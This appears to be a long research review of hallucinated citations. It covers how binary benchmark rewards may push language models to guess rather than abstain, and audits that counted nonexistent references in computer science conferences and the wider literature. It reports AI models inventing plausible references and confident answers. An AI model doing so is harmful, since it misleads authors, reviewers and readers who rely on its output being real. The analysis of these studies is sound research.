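The formulas work less well for the strongest models. If Fable 5.2 replaced abstentions on 1% of the questions with correct answers, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose about 0.14 for hallucination, because the same number of wrong answers would make up a larger share of its remaining failures. Simply subtracting wrong answers would avoid this.

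Most of the index still grades work as passed or failed. In HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, models are asked to state their confidence but are scored only on whether their answers are correct. In a test of long office projects, models can abandon a task but are told not to do so "to escape difficulty". Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work, outside the index, that gives no credit for a task if the response contains a material hallucination. These scoring rules fall well short of the stated confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

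Among developers, the Beam report is the clearest case of adoption. OpenAI's record since its researchers published the proposal is uneven. In June 2026, the arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* quoted Artificial Analysis figures that put the hallucination rate at 86% for GPT-5.5, higher than for GPT-5, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for the open model GLM-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra then abstained on almost none of the Arctic questions, while Astra abstained on most of them. Something in OpenAI's training had evidently changed by then, but these tests cannot show whether it was the reward.

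### From benchmark scores to invented references

Few benchmarks ask for references. AA-Omniscience, for example, excludes questions about publishing details and page numbers, except in fields such as law where the source itself matters. Even if binary grading encourages guessing, it can therefore explain hallucinated citations only if the guessing carries over from other tasks.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an experiment that suggests such habits can carry over to other tasks. A researcher named Yin rewarded a model for correct answers to school mathematics problems, and the model then hallucinated more when using software tools. The paper attributes this to the reward, which gave nothing for any response without the right number. It also notes that the proposed reform has a limit, since changing how a benchmark is scored directly changes training only where developers also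 train on that benchmark.

Damani and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they changed only the reward and compared the results with the same base model. Training with a binary reward raised calibration error on unrelated datasets from 0.40 to 0.46, and from 0.45 to 0.49 when the training was on mathematics. These increases are modest, and the base model was already badly overconfident. On the questions it trained on, the binary-reward model's calibration error fell because it got more answers right while its confidence stayed just as high.

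Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, made the model less likely to abstain when it should have. This fits the incentive argument well, although the study had no comparison copy trained with a different reward at that stage. The 24% drop in the reasoning models is better known but is weaker evidence. Developers trained both models to imitate another model's worked solutions, so a binary reward could have affected them only indirectly.

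The success of new rewards in reducing hallucination does not show that the old rewards caused it. A company that starts paying its clerks to double-check invoices will probably find fewer errors, even if the old pay scheme did not cause them. Base models make things up before any training with rewards. Mohsin and colleagues count evaluation as only one of four sources of hallucination, alongside theoretical limits, flawed training data and the trade-off between creativity and accuracy.

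The evidence so far supports a moderate version of the claim, that binary rewards preserve and sometimes worsen existing overconfidence. How much these rewards contribute to invented references is unknown, because neither Damani and colleagues nor Kirichenko and colleagues asked their models for references. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on questions unrelated to references, one with binary rewards and the other with credit for abstaining, then ask both for papers on obscure topics and count how many exist.

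## Nonexistent references in accepted computer science papers

Asking a chatbot for references shows how often it invents them, but not how many of the invented references end up in published papers. Some of the first large-scale counts of these came from computer science, between December 2025 and February 2026. Computer scientists publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences, and several of the largest put their papers online for free, so outsiders can check thousands of bibliographies.

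### The first finds at ICLR and NeurIPS

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, posts submissions publicly during review. GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its citation checker on 300 submissions to the 2026 conference. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report that the tool flagged 90 submissions and that people then confirmed at least one hallucinated citation in 50 of those. Three to five experts had already reviewed each submission, and most had missed the hallucinated citations.

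Esau and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 300 submissions, so the 17% is not an estimate for the whole conference. Two of the 50 had average ratings of 8 out of 10, which they stress, but 45 averaged below 5, so reviewers would probably have rejected most of them anyway. About a quarter of the listed cases are corrupted references, in which the cited paper exists but the listed authors are wrong. One submission cited a real paper, "Segment everything everywhere all at once", and listed ten authors, none of whom wrote it.

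The company then screened the rest. According to Naddaf and Quill, it checked more than 700,000 citations in ICLR submissions and flagged 9,000, in around 1,000 manuscripts, for human review. That is about 5% of the 19,525 submissions, far below the 17% in the first sample, even with false alarms included. Either the sample was unrepresentative or the later check used a stricter definition.

There were many false alarms. In its retrospective on the review process, ICLR gives the example of a foreign-language paper whose title the authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore looked at each flagged submission. The organisers desk-rejected every submission with a confirmed hallucinated reference, which means they rejected it without waiting for the reviewers' verdict, but authors could appeal. The organisers declined to tell *Nature* how many submissions they had rejected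 for this reason. They desk-rejected 779 for all reasons combined, so rejections for hallucinated references made up at most 4% of submissions, though some authors may have withdrawn affected papers first.

Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, warned in BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations* that a tool that is 99% accurate would wrongly flag 200 of 20,000 submissions. The true number could be much higher, because GPTZero's 99% is the share of flawed citations that the tool catches and does not measure false alarms. In the first sample, 40 of the 90 flagged submissions had no confirmed hallucinated citation.

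*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, January 2026) reports a scan of 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. It lists 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. Thirteen of the 100 were in a single paper on measuring the uncertainty of language models. Some should have been obvious to anyone who read the bibliography. One paper cited an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another cited two works by "Firstname Lastname and Others".

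GPTZero had a commercial interest in these results, and ICLR hired it after the first report. The list is easy to check because it gives each citation in full, but it cannot show a trend. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, GPTZero's co-founder Alex Cui said that AI had made incorrect citations more frequent but gave no figures for earlier years.

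### What the NeurIPS citations looked like

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the 100 citations GPTZero flagged by their most prominent fault. In 66, the authors, title and publication details were all invented. Another 27 mixed real and invented details, such as real authors credited with a paper they never wrote. Four had a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper, two contained unfilled placeholders, and one had an invented title in a real researcher's area.

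Ansari's procedure gave every citation a second label, so the headline finding that all 100 had more than one kind of fault is less striking than it sounds. The most common second label, on 63 citations, means only that the title sounded right for the field. The more useful result is that 33 citations had a misleading identifier as their first or second fault. A reviewer who clicked on one of these links would often have found a real paper and might have looked no further.

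Ansari coded the references alone, and some of the 66 may have begun as real ones. One of the examples of total fabrication is "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation". The authors who cited it told GPTZero that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real paper with the same first author. The citation kept little of the original besides that author's name, so a reader could not have identified the real paper from it.

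Ansari also suggests that a model learned one false reference from contaminated training data, because a 2024 preprint contained the same one. But the preprint appears to be an earlier version of the NeurIPS paper, since both describe a method called NFL-BA. The authors probably carried the reference over from their own draft.

Of the 53 papers, 49 had only one or two of the listed citations. Ansari takes this as a sign of "minimal AI use", but someone who let a model write the whole bibliography might have checked most of it or been lucky. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) quotes GPTZero's chief executive as estimating that around half of the affected papers were probably AI-generated or made heavy use of AI. That estimate relies on detection software, which also makes mistakes.

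### Nearly 18,000 papers on language technology

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, provide the best evidence of a rise. They examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three conferences on language technology. These were ACL, run by the Association for Computational Linguistics, its North American counterpart NAACL, and EMNLP. The papers contained 741,656 citations, too many to check by hand, so the researchers narrowed them down:

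1. Software read the reference lists from the PDFs and split each entry into its title, authors and other parts.
2. The researchers kept entries that mentioned the preprint server arXiv or one of the ACL's venues, because both have good records.
3. They compared each title with those in arXiv, the ACL's archive, OpenAlex and the computer science database DBLP. The similarity score was 1 − d/L, where d is the number of single-character edits that turn one title into the other and L is the length of the longer title. If no title scored at least 0.9, the entry became a candidate. A 60-character title could therefore contain six wrong characters and still pass.
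4. They looked up the candidates by hand. A citation counted as hallucinated if they found no corresponding work, or if the closest work differed in at least two key details, such as the title and authors. They stopped checking a paper after its first confirmed case.

The third step produced 4,104 candidates in 2,950 papers. The fourth step confirmed hallucinated citations in only 295 of those papers. The other 90% were false alarms, often because the software had misread the PDF. Only 5% of papers with a single candidate had a hallucinated citation, compared with 77% of papers with four or more.

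| Conference | Papers | Papers with a confirmed case | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2024 | 1,561 | 2 | 0.1% |
| ACL 2024 | 2,721 | 7 | 0.3% |
| EMNLP 2024 | 2,954 | 11 | 0.4% |
| NAACL 2025 | 1,929 | 35 | 1.8% |
| ACL 2025 | 4,510 | 86 | 1.9% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 4,167 | 154 | 3.7% |

The share rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Because Sakai and colleagues used the same method for both years, flaws in the method are unlikely to explain the ninefold increase. The problem also spread beyond workshops, which tend to be less selective. At EMNLP 2025, 105 of the 154 affected papers were in the main conference or in Findings, its companion publication.

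Sakai and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because they mostly ignored references to journals and books. But their total could slightly overstate the number of papers with nonexistent references, because their definition also covered real works cited with two wrong details. They stopped at the first case in each paper, so they cannot say what share of all citations was false.

Peer review may have filtered out some affected papers. In the review rounds that fed ACL 2025, 30% of the publicly available submissions had at least one candidate nonexistent reference, compared with about 18% of accepted papers. For EMNLP 2025, the figures were 24% and about 19%. This is weak evidence, because most candidates were false alarms and fewer than a fifth of the submissions were public.

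A confirmed case does not prove that the authors used a language model. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent ACL 2024 paper on getting around chatbots' safeguards. At least two papers cite it, and their authors could have copied the reference from Google Scholar in good faith. A model may well have invented the reference, but the number of affected papers does not measure how many authors pasted in a chatbot's answer.

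### Before and after ChatGPT

Sakai and colleagues' data start in 2024, when ChatGPT was already in wide use. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) went back further, comparing the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four unnamed high-performance computing conferences. Their software uses no AI. It searches six sources for each reference and accepts only a perfect match, which typically leaves five to ten references per paper for a person to check. They searched the web for these and, if that failed, looked in the journal volume or proceedings where the work should have been.

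They found no such citations in the 2021 papers. In the 2025 papers they found 38, spread across 13 of 353 papers. The share of affected papers ranged from under 2% at one conference to nearly 6% at another. These differences mean little because some of the proceedings had fewer than 50 papers, so a single affected paper changes the rate by more than two percentage points. The count also includes corrupted references that reword the title of a real paper by the listed authors. The contrast with 2021 is the stronger finding because it holds for all four conferences and for both nonexistent and corrupted references.

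All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of generative AI, but none of the papers' authors disclosed using it for citations. Bienz and colleagues therefore cannot prove that AI caused the errors. In one paper, however, they found a reference to a real work with a web address ending in a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links. That paper's authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar.

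Another citation led to a document on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload a paper. The document had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs and figures with no data in them, and someone had uploaded it on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline. The same profile later added 40 similar papers. An automated search that accepted any online copy would have marked this reference as real.

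Two other studies fit the same pattern. *GhostCite* covers 56,381 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 486 (0.86%) had at least one reference that the researchers could not trace. That average includes years before ChatGPT, so it should be lower than the figures for 2025 alone. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) looked at research on computing education and confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At SIGCSE TS, one of the field's conferences, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Here too, most of the 464 references that the researchers first suspected had innocent explanations.

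Together, these studies make it very likely that nonexistent references became much more common in computer science papers by 2025. The exact rates are less certain, because Sakai and colleagues' 2024 figure is based on 20 papers and Bienz and colleagues' on 13, and the teams distinguished invented from corrupted references differently. The rates also don't apply to other fields, because computer scientists use language models unusually heavily. Audits later in 2026 covered the wider literature.

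### Whether a false reference invalidates a paper

While reviewers were still discussing the 2026 submissions, ICLR announced that hallucinated references breached its code of ethics and that it would desk-reject papers containing them. It would use AI-detection tools to choose which papers to examine, but would act only if a senior academic overseeing the reviews found concrete evidence.

The NeurIPS board was more cautious, telling Goldman that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. The board added that it had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, and that working out the implications would take much more effort.

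The board's example is realistic and may explain the "Mineclip" reference, but it probably does not explain most of GPTZero's list. The newer models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested on this task rarely produced details with no traceable source, but older models without web search may have done worse.

Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that conferences should treat invented references like invented experimental results, and that a false citation is false evidence even when it is accidental. The post describes a friend who, just before a deadline, gave a model a correct reference list and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend and renowned researchers as its authors. Jessica does not much mind whether NeurIPS allows corrections to the 2025 papers,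 but thinks that excusing such errors encourages others to skip checking.

The board is right that a false reference does not make a proof wrong or change an experiment's results. But a paper also makes claims about what others have found and what is new, and those claims often depend on its references. Jessica's stronger point is that authors have little reason to check that a cited paper exists, even though it takes only a minute, if nothing happens when they don't.

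Sakai and colleagues oppose penalties based on hallucinated citations alone. They argue that authors can pick up false entries from databases, that the affected papers were accepted for their substance, and that authors should correct them voluntarily. They would rather give authors a checking tool to use before submission.

During final checks of papers already accepted for its 2026 conference, the ACL found over 100 that cited nonexistent literature. After human experts confirmed each case, the organisers rejected the papers, whether a person or a model had produced the references. The organisers acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. The ACL's executive later decided that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process.

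## The 2026 audits of the wider scientific literature

Three audits from April and May 2026 covered fields beyond computer science, and their totals differ widely. One team estimated that more than 110,000 publications from 2025 cite a nonexistent work. Another found only 4,046 nonexistent references in three years of biomedical papers, and a third put the number at 146,932 in four online collections for 2025 alone. The teams counted different things and could check different references, which probably explains most of the differences.

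### *Nature*'s estimate of 110,000 publications

For their feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, which sells publishers a citation-checking tool called Veracity. The company drew a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers per month from each of five large publishers (Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley). The sample included journal articles, book chapters and conference papers in all the subjects these publishers cover.

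Veracity looks for the closest match to each reference and flags serious faults, such as a wrong title or DOI. A missing work counts as especially suspicious if it should be easy to find, for instance because the databases index the journal named in the reference. Grounded AI then gave each publication a risk score, based on how many serious faults it had and how typical they were of AI. To learn which faults were typical, the company had two models write 20,000 synthetic papers and recorded the citation errors they made.

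*Nature*'s journalists checked by hand the 100 publications with the highest scores. They followed the link or DOI, searched the web, and then looked in the cited journal's archives. Sixty-five publications cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. In another 22, the suspicious references were genuine. The other 13 were unclear, in some cases because they cited non-English regional journals.

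If 65 of about 4,000 publications have a nonexistent reference, the share is 1.6%. Applying that share to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025 gives an estimate of a little over 110,000 with a nonexistent reference.

The count of 65 is small, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 50 to 83, which would give between 88,000 and 145,000 publications. A bigger problem is that nobody checked the publications ranked below the top 100, although Grounded AI had found some risk in a few hundred of them. Since most of the top 100 had a nonexistent reference, some of the next hundred very probably did too. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science also expects the true number to be higher because large publishers have more resources for checking citations than small ones.

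The equal sampling gives a small publisher as much weight as a large one, but this is a lesser flaw because the analysis showed no clear trend across the five. Grounded AI gains business if the problem looks serious, and Springer Nature, which owns *Nature*, is one of the publishers in the sample. The journalists confirmed each of the 65 cases by hand, which limits how much either interest could have affected the result. The estimate of 110,000 publications with at least one nonexistent reference is more likely to be too low than too high.

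### Three years of biomedical papers

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, had a personal reason to look into the problem. In an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Topaz describes using a chatbot to polish a commentary. The chatbot added a reference to a paper that did not exist. Topaz then checked every citation but missed the fake one, which the journal's editor later questioned.

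Topaz and four colleagues published their audit, *Fabricated citations*, as a research letter in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026. They screened papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of full texts, from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026. This gave them 2,471,758 papers with 125.6 million references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method, which worked roughly as follows:

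1. They kept the 97.1 million references that came with an identifier. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), this had to be a PubMed number. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, say that a DOI would also do.
2. Software retrieved the record for that identifier from PubMed and Crossref and compared it with the details in the citing paper.
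3. A series of filters, one of them a language model, removed mismatches with an innocent explanation, such as an abbreviated title.
4. They searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If a title appeared in none of them, they classed the reference as fabricated. If the work existed but had a different identifier, they classed it as a reference error.

With this many references, a system that wrongly flagged one real reference in 10,000 would produce about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the 4,046 fabricated references that Topaz and colleagues reported. They therefore checked a sample of 500 records and found a precision of 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 are probably real. They did not estimate recall, so the number of nonexistent references the system missed is unknown.

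The 4,046 references were in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose steeply:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 |

That is a tenfold increase. The 12-fold increase in many headlines refers to the number of fabricated references, which rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. In early 2026, the rate was 56.9.

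Most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but 246 had three or more. These 246 papers, 9% of those affected, must have contained between 18% and 37% of all the fabricated references. In the worst example, a 2025 paper on techniques for urinary diversion, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were fabricated. The fabricated references listed real urologists as authors and fit the paper's narrow topic.

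Review articles were affected more often than other papers, at 16.7 per 10,000 compared with 10.6. These must be counts of affected papers, because the audit averaged 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000. The difference worries Topaz because the people who write clinical guidelines rely on reviews. However, reviews also have longer reference lists, as Topaz acknowledges, and so more chances to include a false reference. Their higher rate therefore does not show that any given reference in a review is more likely to be false.

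By February 2026, publishers had acted on only about 45 of the 2,810 papers. Topaz told ThePrint that "98.4% of the papers we flagged remain in the literature without correction." Some of the papers were only weeks old at the time, and publishers may not have known about the others, so the figure is better evidence that nobody was checking citations than that publishers refused to act.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) collected some early criticism. Ella Flemyng, who is in charge of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, called the findings serious but said that the letter left out considerable detail about the methods. Those details matter because confidence in the result depends on how well the AI-assisted screening works. Mohammad Hosseini called the analysis "simplistic" because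 it did not separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones. His criticism is about how much harm the references do, which a count cannot measure.

### Counting the excess

Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Cornell, UCLA and Berkeley, posted their audit as a preprint a day after the *Lancet* letter appeared. They measured how many references they could not match to a real work before and after the release of ChatGPT, and attributed the increase to language models. They did not try to decide whether any particular reference was false. Similarly, epidemiologists estimate how many people a heatwave killed by comparing deaths during it with the usual number for the season, without determining the cause of each death.

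The audit covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, from January 2020 to August 2025. arXiv holds preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv holds preprints in biology, and SSRN covers social science, law and the humanities. From PubMed Central, the team took a random 10% of peer-reviewed papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, set out the procedure:

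1. They extracted the title of each reference and left out the 18.2% of references that had none.
2. They searched for each title in the combined records of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. They tolerated small differences, such as three wrong characters or a missing subtitle. This step found 95.1% of the titles.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sorted through the rest, and the researchers dropped references to news stories, reports and other non-academic sources. The model also corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. After a new search, 1.54% of references were still without a match.
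4. They looked for these in Google Scholar. A title passed if Google Scholar had a record of the work itself, or if at least three other papers or records mentioned it. Whatever remained was unmatched.
5. For each month, they estimated how much likelier a reference was to be unmatched than in November 2022. The estimate holds constant the journal or other outlet in which the cited work supposedly appeared, because some outlets are always harder to match.
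6. They multiplied this excess rate by the number of references in that month.
7. Since the data stopped in August 2025, they fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts and used it to fill in the rest of the year. The total for 2025 was 146,932.

Suppose that 0.2% of references were unmatched in November 2022, and 0.5% of a million references were unmatched in some later month. The method attributes the excess 0.3%, or 3,000 references, to language models and treats the other 2,000 as ordinary errors. It therefore predicts that three in five of that later month's unmatched references do not exist. To test the method's predictions, eight students looked up 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections, all from the third quarter of 2025, without using language models. In every collection, the share they judged nonexistent matched the prediction to within sampling error.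 With only 100 references per collection, that error is up to ten percentage points either way, so the check would catch only large mistakes in the method.

In August 2025, the last month with data, the excess was as follows.

| Collection | Papers in the audit | Excess rate | Estimated nonexistent references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
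| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN had by far the highest rate, and PubMed Central accounted for almost two thirds of the total. PubMed Central's count of 8,140 must be an estimate for the whole archive. At a rate of 0.27%, it implies about 3 million references in the month, but the 10% sample has only about 280,000 in an average month. Zhao and colleagues do not mention this scaling.

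The figure of 146,932 is therefore an estimate, not a count of false references found among the 111 million. Much of it comes from multiplying the PubMed Central sample by ten, and the last four months of the year are a forecast. Because the fitted curve keeps rising, those months probably contribute more than a third of the total.

Zhao and colleagues have some reason to call the figure conservative. They left out references without a title, matched titles leniently, and would have counted a false reference as real if three papers had copied it. But their method can't distinguish a real reference with a badly garbled title from an invented one, though they consider such cases relatively rare. The total is probably closer to a lower bound than an upper one, but because it relies on a forecast, it is less certain than its six digits make it look.

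### Many papers with a few false references each

A few authors who let a model write their entire bibliography could have produced most of the excess. Zhao and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing the changes in the shares of lightly and heavily affected papers. The table gives the rises in percentage points.

| Collection | Papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Papers with at least half unmatched |
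|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +3.6 | +0.1 |
| bioRxiv | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| SSRN | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| PubMed Central | +1.4 | +0.02 |

Lightly affected papers increased much more everywhere, which suggests that many authors accept a mixture of real and invented references from a model and miss some of the invented ones. Topaz and colleagues' finding that 91% of affected papers had one or two fabricated references supports this. But both findings are based on counts of papers, and one paper with thirty false references contributes as many as thirty papers with one each. A small group of heavily affected papers could still account for many of the false references, especially on SSRN, where the share of papers with mostly unmatched references rose by two percentage points.

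In PubMed Central, the tenth of journals with the highest impact had clearly lower rates of hallucinated citations than the rest, and the lowest tenth had clearly higher rates. For the journals in between, rates ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent pattern.

### Who cites nonexistent work, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues compared papers that had unmatched references with papers from the same month and field that had none, adjusting for the unmatched references that were probably ordinary errors. Authors who cited nonexistent work had less experience. By the end of 2022, the last author of such a paper, often the senior member of the team, had published 62% fewer papers than the last author of a comparison paper on arXiv, 63% fewer on bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Papers with one author or a small team also had higher rates of nonexistent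 references than those with large teams. This could be because inexperienced researchers know the literature less well and are slower to notice a paper that should not be there, and because fewer people read the reference list in a small team.

By 2025, this gap in output had largely closed. Relative to the comparison group, authors who cited nonexistent work had increased their output by a factor of 1.3 in PubMed Central, about 2 on arXiv and bioRxiv, and 3.1 on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models let inexperienced or careless researchers write more papers, and so spread more false references. That may be right, but newcomers who stay in research tend to catch up with established colleagues even without language models. The result held when the researchers chose comparison authors with the same number of papers in the year of the citation, but this check does not separate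 the effect of language models from normal career growth.

Hallucinated references tend to credit researchers who are already prominent. On arXiv, the names in nonexistent references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match any researcher's publication record, so some of the names are invented too. The researchers whose names did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references, and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have a male name. This is what one would expect if models compose references from the names that appear most often in their training text.

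Part of the difference could come from the name matching. A made-up name will match somebody if it is common, and a search can mistake the papers of several people with the same name for the work of one prolific author. Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by counting only papers on subjects close to the citing paper's, and the results barely changed when they made this filter stricter or looser.

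The invented author lists are also shorter than real ones, and the last author is less often the more established researcher. In many fields the senior researcher is listed last, but a model that generates plausible names one after another would not necessarily follow that custom.

The real references in the affected papers also favoured prominent authors. If models suggested many of these references, the effect on who gets cited could be much larger than that of the false references alone. This is the most speculative of the findings, because nobody knows which real references came from a model, and a newcomer who cites only the best-known names in the field would produce the same pattern.

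### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not carry out peer review. One member of the research team, Paul Ginsparg, founded arXiv, and the team was able to study 30,981 submissions that moderators had rejected since January 2022. By August 2025, the excess rate in rejected submissions had reached 2.2%, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv ended up on the site.

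This is unsurprising and hardly a failure of moderation, since moderators are not asked to check references. They decide whether a submission belongs on arXiv, often from its title and abstract. The higher rate among rejected papers suggests that nonexistent references tend to come with other faults that moderators do notice.

The results for journals are more worrying, because journals ask reviewers to judge the whole paper. The researchers identified 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, journals or conferences had published 3,992 of these, and 2,241 of the published versions were in PubMed Central's open-access collection. The researchers compared these versions with the preprints and estimated that 85.3% of the preprints' nonexistent references remained after publication.

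The comparison shows that peer review and copy-editing seldom remove a false reference from a paper that is otherwise good enough to publish. The survival rate covers only published papers, so it would still be high at a journal that rejected every manuscript with ten false references but missed the false reference in every manuscript with only one.

Publication also makes false references look more real. Since 2024, a growing share of references has had a Google Scholar entry but no sign of an actual paper. An author who checks a suspicious reference may find such an entry and take it as confirmation that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues expect this to make false references harder to detect. Their rule of accepting any title with three mentions would also become less reliable as these entries accumulate.

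### Why one month can exceed three years

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 nonexistent references in August 2025. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 added to the same archive over more than three years.

An excess rate of 0.27%, in papers with about 51 references each, comes to some 1,400 nonexistent references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues' rate for the last quarter of 2025 was 51.3 per 10,000 papers, lower by a factor of more than 25. The size of the collections does not explain the difference, because Topaz and colleagues examined all the papers in the open-access part of the archive, and the estimate from the 10% sample applies to a collection of much the same size. Growth of the problem over time does not explain it either, because the two estimates cover nearly the same period.

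Most of the difference probably comes from the identifiers. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed number, so Topaz and colleagues' system could examine an invented reference only if it carried another work's identifier. Language models sometimes supply such identifiers. A Retraction Watch reader who commented on the audit suggested that publishers' software also adds them, by attaching the number of a similar-looking paper when it prepares a reference list. This seems likely because few journals ask authors for PubMed numbers, but the reader gave no direct evidence.

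An invented reference would not have been checked if it had no identifier or had a DOI that did not work. The same reader pointed to a 2025 materials science paper with nine suspect references whose DOIs do not work, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

Topaz and colleagues left out 28.5 million references, or 23% of the total. If all the nonexistent references they missed were in that group, an overall rate of 0.27% would require about 1.2% of the group to be nonexistent. That share is high but believable, since the group would include nearly every invented reference along with books, reports and older papers.

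The audits also used different criteria. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference only if its details disagreed with its identifier, it passed all their filters, and its title was in none of four databases. Zhao and colleagues counted the unmatched titles in excess of the number they would have expected in 2022. Their method does not depend on identifiers, but it also counts some corrupted titles and cannot show which individual references are false.

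| | Naddaf and Quill | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Publications with a nonexistent reference | References, and papers containing them | References |
| What they could check | By hand, the 100 most suspicious of about 4,000 publications | References with an identifier | References with a title |
| What counts | No trace of the work after a search by hand | Identifier belongs to another work and no database has the title | Unmatched titles above the level of November 2022 |
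| Result for 2025 | 1.6% of publications | 0.22% of papers | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, depending on the collection (August) |
| Identifies individual cases | Yes | Yes | No |

*Nature*'s estimate fits the larger figures better. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one nonexistent reference had risen by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. *Nature*'s 1.6% is just below that range, as one would expect from a check that stopped after 100 publications. The 0.22% from Topaz and colleagues is a loose lower bound. Their audit is most useful for its list of individual papers and for its trend, since the system worked the same way throughout. The other two are better guides to the scale of the problem in biomedicine.

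### Whether language models are the cause

The evidence that language models are responsible for the fabricated references is circumstantial but strong. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause of the references they found. They list paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possibilities, and also mention changes in which journals the archive indexes. The method Zhao and colleagues used could not trace any single reference to a model either.

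The rate of unmatched references was stable in all four collections until late 2022, rose in 2023, and climbed fastest from mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues also found the sharpest increase in mid-2024, and they attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days that a biomedical paper usually spends between submission and publication. This cannot be the whole explanation, because preprints usually appear within days and their rate rose fastest at the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models became able to search the web and compile bibliographies around then, so more authors began using them for references as well as prose. They offer no direct evidence for this beyond the timing.

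Nonexistent references are also more common in subfields with more AI-assisted writing. The researchers ran Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, on 127,182 arXiv abstracts and compared the results with the rate of nonexistent references in each subfield. The correlation was 0.441 with Pangram and 0.363 with a different detection method. Squaring the larger figure gives 0.19, so differences in AI writing account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers with more signs of AI writing also had more nonexistent references. These results suggest that AI use contributes to the problem, but the evidence is indirect, because an author can have a model polish an abstract and still compile the bibliography by hand. And subfields with many newcomers might both use more AI and check references less carefully.

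Errors by the matching software are the most obvious alternative explanation. Badalova and Mayr tested five publicly available checking tools on 104 references, 71 of which were sound. The best tool wrongly flagged 20 of the 71, and the worst flagged 53. Better software can also change a match rate suddenly. In November 2026, OpenAlex introduced a new way of linking references to the works they cite, and the share it could link rose from 67% to 84% (Meyer, 2026, *444 million new citations*).

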